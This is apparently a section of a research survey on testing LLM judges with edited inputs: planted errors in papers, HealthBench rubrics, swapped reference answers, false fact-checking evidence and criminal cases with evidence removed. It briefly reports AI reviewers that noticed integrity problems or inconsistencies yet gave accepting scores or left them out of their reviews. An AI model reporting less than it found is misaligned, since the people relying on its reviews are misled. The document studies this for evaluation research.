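When a judge receives one sentence with its evidence, it only has to compare them. In a full paper, it must first find the altered claim and the passages that are relevant to it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) groups planted errors by how much context a reader needs to catch them. One group contains slips that can be caught within one equation, while others contain errors in claims, logic or experiments that require context from a paragraph or the whole paper.

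Other passages can make the change easier or harder to detect. Suppose the tester changes 0.907 to 0.807 in a table but overlooks a sentence that repeats the old number. The judge can now find a contradiction, but a typing error would explain it, and the argument may still be sound. If the tester changes every mention, there is no such contradiction, and the judge has to notice that the result no longer supports the conclusion. If the tester instead invents a 7% gain, the judge has to check all the results to be sure that no experiment produced it.

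Deleting text from a paper can leave a judge even less to find than inserting a mistake. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. General-purpose models found the first set of errors so easily that the set could not distinguish between the models. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes.

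The judge may not see the altered passage. Dycke and Gurevych cut off the end of any paper that was longer than a model could handle well, and they suspect that Phi-4 lost important content this way when the prompt also contained guidelines. If a judge misses a flaw in the part that was cut, the failure is due to the set-up and isn't evidence about the judge's reasoning.

The overall score combines soundness with novelty, clarity and importance, so a judge may detect a flaw but give it less weight than the paper's strengths. Some judges also give nearly every paper the same score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group when they read only the text. If a judge's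 score doesn't distinguish rejected papers from accepted ones, an unchanged score after one edit doesn't show whether the judge detected the edit.

### Noticing a flaw without lowering the score

When a flaw leaves the score unchanged, the judge may have missed the flaw or detected it without lowering the score. The review text can help show which happened. In *BadScientist* (2025), models reviewing fabricated papers often raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

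If the judges tested by Dycke and Gurevych had often done this, the number of soundness comments should have risen while the score stayed the same. The number did not rise significantly for any of them. But a count is a crude measure, because a judge that always lists four weaknesses might replace one complaint about soundness with a complaint about the planted flaw, leaving the count unchanged. The data also don't show whether a judge never found the relevant passages or found them and failed to see the faulty reasoning, as Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge.

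*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, June 2026), a follow-up study, checked whether reviews named the planted flaw. It reused 115 of the papers, each with an edited finding, an edited result and an edited conclusion. A model compared each review's list of weaknesses with a description of the flaw. The judge ProReviewer did best, naming 27% of the flaws. AI-Scientist-v2, running on a much larger model, was second with 21%, and two judges trained on human reviews named 2% and 5%.

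Edits that may not have introduced a real flaw do not seem to explain these misses. The human annotators disagreed most about conclusions, yet AI-Scientist-v2 named 27% of the flaws in conclusions and only 9% of those in findings. These rates may be slightly too high, because a general complaint about overstated claims could match the planted flaw by chance. The researchers did not check how often the same complaint appeared in reviews of the unedited papers.

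ProReviewer also keeps a log of claims, questions and notes while it reads, which gives some evidence of what it noticed before writing the review. Fang and colleagues examined 50 edited conclusions that its reviews had missed. In 44% of them, the log recorded the inconsistency and the review left it out in favour of other weaknesses. If that sample is typical, ProReviewer noticed about

0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44 ≈ 0.59

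of the altered conclusions, but reported fewer than half of those it noticed. With only 50 cases, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Some log entries might also have appeared for the original paper, since an accepted paper can already overstate its conclusions.

In about half of the sampled misses on results, ProReviewer had not compared the altered number with the relevant table or figure. It could have recorded a claim of improvement as supported even though the edited table contradicted it. Better selection of what goes into the review would recover some of the missed conclusions, but not these numbers. Fang and colleagues did not test whether naming a flaw lowered the score.

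### Tests of newer models

The most capable models in these tests appear in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026). Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general issues, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each model reviewed the papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and again with a 978-line prompt of detailed checking instructions. The table gives the share of errors found, with 95% intervals.

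| Judge | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | short | 60.5% ± 6.0 | 63.9% ± 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | detailed | 61.3% ± 6.6 | 81.1% ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 36.7% ± 8.5 | 43.9% ± 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | detailed | 53.3% ± 9.1 | 72.2% ± 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | short | 11.9% ± 5.8 | 11.1% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | detailed | 37.3% ± 5.7 | 51.1% ± 5.6 |

These rates are much higher than those on the edited research logic, but the errors are different. Many are local, such as a changed sign in an equation or percentages that add up to more than 100. The general group is the closest match to the earlier edits because it includes contradictions between methods and results or between the abstract and the body. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 72.7% of that group in astrophysics and 84.4% in machine learning. But the group's subtle errors are typing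 mistakes, so these figures do not measure only how often the model detects faulty arguments.

Claude Opus 4.7 also ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it read files and run calculations. With the same tools, replacing the short prompt with the detailed one raised error detection from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. The model could evidently find many of the errors it missed with the short prompt, but had not looked for them. In astrophysics, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line checking scripts with the detailed prompt and none with the short one.

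Zubeldia and colleagues also had the judges review unedited copies. For the general-purpose models, between 1.0% and 22.7% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false, depending on the model, prompt and field. This rate of false complaints can't replace a repeat baseline or an invariance rate, because a judge whose complaints are all accurate could still make different ones after a harmless edit.

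The study did not measure scores, and because each edited copy contained four errors, a lower score would not have shown which errors had lowered it. Neither Zubeldia and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison of critical and neutral edits, so it is still unknown whether the newer models would lower a paper's score for one broken link in its argument.

A test could separate the possible failures by giving the same judge each edited paper in full, and then only the altered claim with the passages that bear on it. If the judge identifies the flaw only in the short version, it has trouble finding the relevant passages. If it identifies the flaw in the full paper but gives the same score as it gave the unedited paper, the problem is in the scoring, provided people agree the flaw is serious enough to lower the score.

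## Judges of health advice working from a rubric

When a judge gives a whole paper one score, the paper's strengths can outweigh a flaw the judge detected. A rubric reduces that risk by splitting the evaluation into criteria, each with its own verdict. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of conversations about health, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to them, positive for desirable content and negative for errors. A judge decides whether a response satisfies each criterion. The response's score is the sum of its points divided by the maximum possible.

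*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the source of the 493 pairs in the worked example, tested a judge on HealthBench in two experiments. The researchers changed the response and kept the criterion in one, and did the reverse in the other.

### Predicting verdicts without the response

The researchers define a rubric artifact as a signal in a criterion's wording that makes the judge's verdict predictable without the response. To look for one, they trained a classifier on the text of the criteria alone to predict the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on answers from four models. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for one that always guesses the same verdict. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge considered violated.

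A perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable from the criterion, so this predictability does not show that the judge is at fault. Most health answers probably satisfy "advises the user to see a doctor if symptoms persist", and few satisfy "gives the correct starting dose of a second drug". Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's medical summaries, 30% describe content to avoid. A decent answer does not satisfy a criterion that describes a mistake, such as "fails to mention dehydration", which may be why the word "fail" predicts a negative verdict. Physicians' verdicts also vary with the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes 15.8% of their variance to it.

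The researchers accept that some criteria may be harder to satisfy than others. They ran the paired experiments to distinguish this explanation from a fault in the judge.

### One criterion, two responses

For the first experiment, they sampled 500 conversations and took one criterion from each. Mistral-7B, another small model, then wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. They inspected the pairs by hand before Qwen judged them. Each of the 493 valid pairs could have one of four outcomes.

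| Response meant to satisfy | Response meant to violate | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| judged satisfied | judged violated | 186 | 37.7% |
| judged violated | judged satisfied | 88 | 17.8% |
| judged satisfied | judged satisfied | 107 | 21.7% |
| judged violated | judged violated | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the first row contains correct flips. Counting every change of verdict, as R does, gives 274 pairs (55.6%), but almost a third of those changes went in the wrong direction. (The paper's text says that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of pairs, but the counts in its table give 44.4%.)

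*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses a measure that subtracts the number of wrong-direction changes from the number of correct ones and divides by the number of pairs. Here that gives (186 − 88) ÷ 493, or 19.9 percentage points. A judge that changed its verdict at random would score about zero, however often it did so.

Ghafouri's results show why this is useful. She inserted clinical errors into records of agents working in a simulated hospital system, and six judges assessed the correct and faulty versions. When the error left the agent's final answer unchanged and the judges saw only that answer, they could not tell the versions apart and scored −1 point. They flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty, so their detection rate alone would have looked respectable. When they saw the full record, they scored 75 points.

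### What unrelated verdicts would produce

The counts in the table also show how much the pairing adds. The judge labelled 293 of the 493 satisfying responses as satisfying (59.4%), and gave the same label to 195 of the 493 violating responses (39.6%). The comparison below is calculated from these published counts and does not appear in the study.

Suppose the judge's verdict on one response in a pair had no connection with its verdict on the other, but the two overall rates stayed the same. The expected share of correct flips would be

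0.594 × (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.359.

The judge achieved 37.7%, less than two points more. Wrong-direction flips would make up 16.0% of pairs, compared with the 17.8% observed.

The judge did respond to differences between the responses, but only weakly. It favoured the satisfying responses by 19.9 points, which is far too much to be chance. A judge that ignored the responses would call both kinds satisfied equally often, and at this judge's overall rate it would average about 25% correct flips. The actual correct-flip rate of 37.7% is about what the weak preference would produce on its own, so it is not evidence of any further ability to tell the two members of a pair apart.

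The comparison also gives some evidence about the rubric artifact. If a criterion's wording pushed the judge towards one verdict, it would push the verdicts on both responses in a pair the same way, since they share the criterion. Unchanged verdicts should then be more common than the 48.0% expected if the two verdicts were unrelated. They were slightly less common, at 44.4%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experiment therefore shows no sign of an artifact, but it can't exclude a small one, because a mixture of easy and hard pairs would lower the share of unchanged verdicts and could hide it.

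Some of the judge's apparent errors may be faults in the pairs. If a criterion describes content to avoid, such as "recommends antibiotics for a cold", a model asked to satisfy it might instead write a good answer that advises against antibiotics. A judge that read the criterion literally would then be right, but the pair would count as a wrong-direction flip. The study does not report how many criteria were of this kind, or how often its human checkers agreed.

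Because Mistral wrote whole responses, the two members of a pair may also differ in length, tone and quality, so a judge could flip its verdict correctly without relying on the content that the criterion covers. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the researchers report no baseline from repeated runs. The study also didn't test edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, so it has no invariance rate to report alongside R.

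We can infer little about current frontier judges from these figures. HealthBench's standard judge, GPT-4.1, is no longer new, and the open models tested in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) almost matched its agreement with physicians. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much smaller and older than those models.

### Reversing the criterion

A tester can also keep the response fixed and edit the criterion. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) paraphrased and reordered criteria without changing their meaning, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) did something similar with safety policies.

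The second experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used reversed criteria, which were meant to reverse the verdict. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations with responses by the models Gemma and LLaMA, had Mistral-7B reverse the criteria, and again checked the results by hand. The table compares Qwen's verdicts on the same response under the original and reversed criteria. The LLaMA counts add up to 999.

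| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma responses | LLaMA responses |
|---|---|---|
| different | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| satisfied both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| violated both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

The study calls every change a "desired flip". But nobody had established whether each response satisfied the original criterion, so both verdicts may be wrong in some of these changes. The percentages in the first row are therefore values of R, and the correct-flip rates could be lower.

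The judge returned "satisfied" in only 184 of its 2,000 verdicts on Gemma's responses, so at most 184 pairs could have changed, and 168 did. For LLaMA, the limit was 384 pairs. If the two verdicts in each pair had been unrelated, with "satisfied" just as rare, 17.0% of Gemma's pairs and 32.7% of LLaMA's would have changed, almost exactly the observed rates. The low flip rates therefore mainly reflect how rarely the judge returned "satisfied".

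Whether that was an error depends on how Mistral reversed the criteria. If the original criterion is "advises the user to see a doctor", the reversal could be its negation ("does not advise the user to see a doctor") or its opposite ("advises the user not to see a doctor"), and the correct verdicts differ.

| Response | Original: "advises seeing a doctor" | Negation: "does not advise seeing a doctor" | Opposite: "advises against seeing a doctor" |
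|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor." | satisfied | violated | violated |
| does not mention doctors | violated | satisfied | violated |
| "Don't see a doctor." | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

Negating a criterion always changes the correct verdict, but replacing it with its opposite may not. A response that does not mention doctors violates both the criterion and its opposite, so a judge that returns "violated" both times is right. This could account for many of the pairs judged violated both times, because Gemma and LLaMA did not write their responses with the criterion in mind and may often have left out its subject. In the first experiment, where Mistral wrote responses for the criterion, the judge returned "satisfied" about half the time.

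The experiment therefore can't establish how often the judge failed to follow the reversed criterion. A repeat would need to negate each criterion exactly and collect human verdicts on the response under both versions of the criterion. The researchers say they have not established that the wording had a causal effect. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, nonetheless cite the study as showing that rubric wording can drive judges' scores.

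### Changing one detail of a criterion

Newer judges can follow a small change to a criterion, at least when the change is concrete. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. In 44 of them only the criteria needed changing, so the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, could grade the same responses from 18 models under both the translated criteria and the adapted ones.

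One conversation concerned acute chest pain. The translated criterion required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 responses met it. After physicians replaced these numbers with the Japanese one, 119, the judge marked 48 responses as meeting the criterion. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number, so the judge's verdicts seem to have depended on the right detail. This case is easy because the judge only has to find a number, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

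Across all the edited criteria, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same responses again under unchanged criteria.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeat baseline) | 7.3% |
| New translation by a language model | 10.7% |
| Adaptation to Japanese medicine | 25.5% |

The new translations, which were meant to preserve the substance, changed verdicts only 3.4 percentage points more often than repetition did. The adaptations changed them 18.2 points more often. The 18.2-point figure is not a sensitivity rate, because many adaptations should leave the verdict unchanged. For instance, a response that mentions no emergency number violates both versions of the chest-pain criterion.

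The physicians also found faults in the original criteria, which supports the suspicion that such faults caused some of the failures in the earlier study. In one rubric, stopping a medication earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another. Other criteria deducted points for correct first aid.

Rewriting unclear criteria does not necessarily help. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most, without showing it any human verdicts. On HealthBench, the rewriting did not noticeably increase agreement among the judges. Their agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this drop was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

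### Errors that no criterion covers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests responses written around a criterion, but in practice a response can contain a dangerous error that none of its criteria mention. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single clinical error into each answer, left the rest unchanged, and scored both versions with the same rubric. These edits are much closer to one-clause counterfactuals than Mistral's rewritten responses are. Clinicians who reviewed a sample considered the error serious enough to change diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of their assessments.

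The two versions most often received identical scores. The researchers also calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. This rate was 0.599 on HealthBench, where 0.5 means no discrimination. The pattern held when the researchers regraded a set of HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common outcome for every judge.

In many of these ties, the judge probably made no error. If an edit raises the recommended dose to a hundred times the safe amount and no criterion concerns the dose, the edit is verdict-preserving, even though a doctor would reject the answer. Farrow and colleagues similarly conclude that the main limit is what the rubric covers. Criteria written for the specific question distinguished the two versions better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), though still poorly.

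A judge should ignore irrelevant text in an answer unless a criterion covers brevity or relevance. Padding does not affect whether an answer gives the right emergency number, for example. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing rubric-based benchmarks, instead pads answers with off-topic material and treats the padding as damage that a judge should notice.

Adding criteria for known kinds of error closes some of the gaps. With a criterion about fabricated evidence, the judge detected 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics that Farrow and colleagues had inserted. But it also frequently flagged real evidence as fabricated, particularly studies published after its training data ended, which led it to reject accurate answers.

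## Judges given altered evidence or reference answers

A judge that rejects a real study because it is newer than the judge's training data is relying on its own outdated knowledge. To measure this reliance, a tester can leave the judged claim or answer unchanged and edit the material the judge should check it against. For example, an answer that says a bridge reopened in May is right if the reference answer is May, but wrong once the tester changes the reference to June.

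### A false answer in the key

In benchmarks of factual questions, the judge often receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate matches the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a false one and had 13 judges grade the same candidates again. They used about 3,450 questions from four collections. One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the true reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only false references that conflicted with the judges' own beliefs.

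GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer for each reference, so every question has four answer-reference pairs. Swapping the reference should change the verdict on the Buffon answer from correct to incorrect (a forward counterfactual) and the verdict on the Joyce John answer from incorrect to correct (a reverse counterfactual). The table shows how often six of the judges gave the right verdict on NQ-Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions, with random swaps.

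| Judge | True reference, true answer | True reference, false answer | False reference, true answer | False reference, matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 99.7% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 96.2% |
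| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

By these figures, GPT-4o's correct-flip rate is 86% to 92% in the forward direction but only 25% to 27% in reverse. A tester who graded only the true answers would have concluded that GPT-4o follows the reference well.

GPT-4o's verdicts do not quite fit Lee and colleagues' conclusion that judges disregard a false reference and fall back on their own knowledge. When the reference named somebody else, GPT-4o rejected true answers like the Buffon one 92% of the time, whereas a judge that disregarded the reference would have accepted them. It also rejected most answers that matched the false reference, so an answer seems to have needed to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small Qwen model, which reasons before giving its verdict, often accepted an answer that agreed with either. On the science questions in SciQ, it accepted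 the true answer against a false reference 76% of the time.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between judges, although the paper also describes it as substantial for all of them and argues that larger models do not avoid it. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2% on SciQ, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight comparisons. Reasoning seems to matter more than size here, since Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open and its reasoning version lost 7.2. Asking an older model to reason does not reliably reduce the loss. When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning first, its loss after random swaps fell from 27.1 to 15.7 points on one collection but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 on another.

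### What the judge already knows

Lee and colleagues made further swaps to test whether the judge's own knowledge causes the errors. When a judge's answer to a question differed from the true reference, they used that answer as the false reference, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges can evidently compare an answer with a reference when the reference matches their own answer.

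Replacing a person with somebody famous caused larger losses than replacing them with somebody obscure. The claim that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man conflicts with what a judge is likely to have learned about him, whereas a judge may have learned nothing that rules out an unfamiliar name. The losses were also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly, such as who currently holds an office, where a model's knowledge is less certain.

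Disagreement with the judge's knowledge explains only part of the drop. Plausible swaps also contradicted the judges' knowledge, yet on NQ-Open Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3.5 points with them, compared with 33.4 with random swaps. The difference may be that a random swap often makes the reference absurd. In one example, the reference names the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and failed the candidate that matched the reference. A human grader might also suspect an error in the answer key. GPT-4o lost 13.0 points even with plausible swaps and almost nothing when the false reference was its own answer, so conflict with its knowledge does seem to matter even when the reference is not absurd.

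### Fact-checking with false evidence

Fact-checking models may receive a whole passage of evidence, rather than the few words of a usual reference answer, and that passage may be wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how seven models respond to such passages. They took claims from three fact-checking collections and asked each model several times, without evidence, whether to support or refute each claim. If every run gave the same verdict, they counted the model as confident. They then showed false evidence to models that had been right and true evidence to models that had been wrong.

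For some of the false evidence, GPT-4o found the entities in a passage that influenced the verdict and replaced each with another of the same type. For the rest, it wrote a new passage that contradicted the correct verdict. Neither method produces one-clause counterfactuals, since even the entity edits usually change several details. The table shows how often each kind of evidence changed a confident verdict.

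| Model | Right verdicts changed by false evidence | Wrong verdicts changed by true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 70% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues define a margin as the share of wrong verdicts that true evidence corrects minus the share of right verdicts that false evidence reverses. The margin is zero for a model that never changes its verdict in response to evidence, and also for one that always adopts the verdict the evidence supports. Among confident verdicts, only DeepSeek's margin is clearly positive, and GPT-4o-mini's is −35 points.

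It would be strange if false evidence were inherently more convincing than true evidence, and the way the researchers obtained the passages offers another explanation. The instructions for the rewritten passages asked for convincing fake content that contradicts a true claim or supports a false one. The true evidence came from real sources, which may not address the claim directly. In one published example, the claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The true evidence says only that the law is nearly five years old and served as a blueprint for federal legislation. A model that wrongly supported this claim would have no reason to change its verdict after reading that. The comparison may therefore reflect how directly each passage bears on the claim as well as how well the model recognises the truth. (Mistral's figures need particular caution, because without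 evidence it was right about only 15% of claims in a task with two options.)

A separate set of 3,995 claims, all true, concerned events after the models' training. When given true evidence about these events, Llama3-8B changed 95% of its confident wrong verdicts, compared with 31% in the main test. Sun and colleagues take such results as a sign that models accept new information more readily than corrections. But every correct change in this set is from refute to support, so a model that supported any claim accompanied by a passage would score 100%. Detecting such a model would require false claims about new events.

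### The audit of 100 edited passages

Three people checked a sample of 100 false passages and decided each question by majority vote. The passages passed the four checks at these rates.

| Question | Entities replaced | Passage rewritten | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage still concern the claim? | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Does it contain the intended factual conflict? | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Does it point to the wrong verdict, as intended? | 90% | 86% | 88% |
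| Is it fluent and free of obvious artefacts? | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76. Sun and colleagues count a passage as valid if it passes the first three checks, but they do not report how many passed all three. Based on the separate pass rates, the share must be between 74% and 88%.

Passages that fail to mislead make the models look more resistant, because keeping a correct verdict is easy when nothing contradicts it. If 12% of the passages were harmless and Llama3-8B kept its verdict on all of them, its persistence on the rest would be about 20% instead of the reported 30%. For DeepSeek, the same correction lowers persistence from 72% to 68%.

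One of the paper's examples shows how a replacement can fail. The claim is that the US carried out airstrikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in spring 2025, and the evidence describes a campaign against Houthi targets there that began in March 2025. The edited passage moves the campaign to Oman and to March 2026, and changes its name and the president. It no longer supports the claim, but it doesn't contradict it either, since both campaigns could have happened. The correct verdict based on the passage alone is therefore "not enough evidence", which the models could not give.

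### Is it sensible to ignore a false reference?

The two studies give opposite scores to a judge that trusts its own knowledge over the supplied material, treating this as an error in the goalkeeper example and a success in the fact-checking test.

It is reasonable to want a judge to resist a wrong reference answer, because answer keys contain mistakes and a judge that follows them gives credit for false answers. If the reference names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, most people would want the judge to notice the error. Lee and colleagues reply that facts change, that some test sets use invented answers on purpose, and that the judge's task is to compare the candidate answer with the reference it is given.

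Their reply is stronger where the judge's knowledge is unreliable. A disagreement between the judge and the reference may come from outdated knowledge or from a faulty reference, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Developers supply references partly to avoid depending on the judge's knowledge. If the judge overrides the reference whenever the two conflict, the published score also mixes two standards without showing which one decided a particular item.

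The main prompt in the swapped-reference test came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. It defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and does not contradict it. Under that definition, an answer that matches the false reference is correct, although the prompt does not mention that a reference might be false. A second prompt warns GPT-4o that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and tells it to use only the reference. With this prompt, GPT-4o's loss of accuracy after random swaps fell from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. Some of the original loss may therefore have come from an unclear instruction. The remaining loss is the judge's failure to follow an explicit one.

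The fact-checking prompt instructs the model to use both the supplied information and its internal knowledge, but gives no rule for conflicts between them. Sun and colleagues score the verdicts against real-world facts, so their persistence rate measures factual accuracy under misleading evidence, not obedience to the prompt, which permits either choice. If the prompt had restricted the model to the passage, DeepSeek's 72% persistence rate would have counted as a 72% failure rate wherever the passage actually contradicted the claim.

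Before choosing the metamorphic relation, a tester therefore has to decide whether the judge should grade by the reference answer or by the truth. Replacing the reference is a verdict-changing edit if the judge should grade by it. If the reference is only one source of evidence about the truth, replacing it with a false answer is a verdict-preserving edit, like adding the misleading expert notes discussed earlier. A developer who wants to catch mistakes in the references can also have the judge grade strictly by the reference and report any suspected mistake in a separate field. The grade then always measures agreement with the reference, and a person can check the disputed references.

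It is hard for a judge to decide whether to trust a passage or its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues propose running the model several times with and without the passage, and usually trusting whichever source gives more consistent answers. Across six models, this method was 57% to 63% accurate when averaged over true and false evidence. A model that always believed the passage would get 50%. One that ignored every passage would keep its unaided accuracy, which for Qwen3-32B was 88% in the main test, compared with 63% for the proposed method. If the claims in the two tests are similar, Qwen would have done better without any evidence. That advantage depends on half the evidence being false, which is presumably a much larger share than a normal search would return.

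### Removing evidence from a criminal case

A criminal case avoids much of this conflict because a model has no independent knowledge of what a particular defendant did, but the model may still have a general tendency to convict. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by removing evidence from Chinese cases and asking whether the remaining facts established a given charge. This test changed facts that can decide the case, unlike the one that varied irrelevant facts about the parties.

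They made four versions of each case. The table illustrates them with an invented theft.

| Version | Facts given to the judge | Charge established? |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | "On a rainy Tuesday, the defendant cut the lock on a neighbour's bicycle, took it without permission and sold it." | yes |
| Shortened but sufficient | the same sentence without "On a rainy Tuesday" | yes |
| Shortened and insufficient | "On a rainy Tuesday, the defendant took a bicycle and sold it." | no |
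| Allegation only | "The defendant is accused of stealing a bicycle." | no |

The shortened but sufficient version is the control. It is the reverse of an irrelevant-context variant: it removes background instead of adding it. Without this control, a judge that convicted whenever the description was long would appear to follow the evidence.

The judges were two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B. Wang and colleagues tested them unmodified, after ordinary fine-tuning on matched cases, and after PROSE, which alters selected weights in one layer. It is optimised to reverse unsupported convictions, with a penalty for changes that affect supported ones. The table gives the error rates on 200 cases, each in all four versions.

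| Judge | Insufficient evidence, charge accepted | Sufficient evidence, charge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 63.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, PROSE | 49.5% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4-9B, unmodified | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, PROSE | 48.8% | 7.5% |

Each rate combines two of the four versions, but it still limits what the rate for each version could be. The unmodified Qwen judge rejected 3.3% of the sufficient cases, so it can't have rejected more than about 6.5% of the shortened ones. Deleting background therefore had little effect, as it should. The unmodified GLM judge accepted 84.3% of the insufficient cases, so it must have accepted at least 68% of those that contained only an allegation. The fine-tuned judges accepted at least 93% of the allegation-only cases.

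The fine-tuned judges had done very well on the kind of case they were trained on. Those cases came in 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges, and the two cases in each pair differed in one decisive condition, such as what the defendant did or whether he could be held responsible. Fine-tuned Qwen scored almost 99% on new pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut specific to how they built the pairs, much as a surface predictor can match labels without using the evidence. It may also have learned to react to a fact that contradicts the charge, which would not help when the necessary fact is missing.

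PROSE reduced unsupported convictions, but the combined rate does not show how well it handles a single missing element. Half of the insufficient cases contain only an allegation. A judge that rejected all of those and accepted 99% of the cases with a missing element would have an error rate of 49.5%, exactly what the PROSE version of Qwen had. The judges' scores suggest that something like this partly happened. With PROSE, the average score, which is positive when the judge favours conviction, was negative for bare allegations and slightly positive for shortened, insufficient cases. The allegations also follow a fixed template, so the judge might recognise them by their form.

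Wang and colleagues used the matched pairs to check whether PROSE had only made the judge more reluctant to convict. For comparison, they lowered every case's score by the same amount, chosen to correct as many unsupported convictions as PROSE did. This uniform change reversed 17.5% of Qwen's correct convictions and 24.3% of GLM's, while PROSE reversed 8.5% and 7.1%. PROSE had therefore made the judges respond more to the decisive condition. However, on the evidence test, the PROSE version of Qwen rejected four times as many supported charges as the unmodified model.

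### Verdicts with more than two values

A criminal court can manage with two verdicts because it must resolve doubt in favour of the accused. An unproven charge and a disproven charge therefore both end in "not established". Most fact-checking has no such rule for missing evidence. If a source doesn't give the date a bridge reopened, a fact-checker can't conclude that the bridge did not reopen in May.

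In the invented example below, the claim is "The bridge reopened in May", and each row after the first shows the first row's evidence with one edit.

| Edit | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The council reopened the bridge in May." | supported |
| Delete | "The council reopened the bridge." | not enough evidence |
| Replace | "The council reopened the bridge in June." | refuted |
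| Add | "The council reopened the bridge in May. The engineer's log gives June." | conflicting |

The four verdicts are the possible combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions, whether the evidence contains support for the claim and whether it contains anything against it. Deleting "in May" changes the answer to the first question, and adding the engineer's log changes the answer to the second. Replacing "May" with "June" changes both. A tester who expects the opposite verdict whenever decisive evidence is deleted will penalize a good judge and reward one that treats missing support as refutation.

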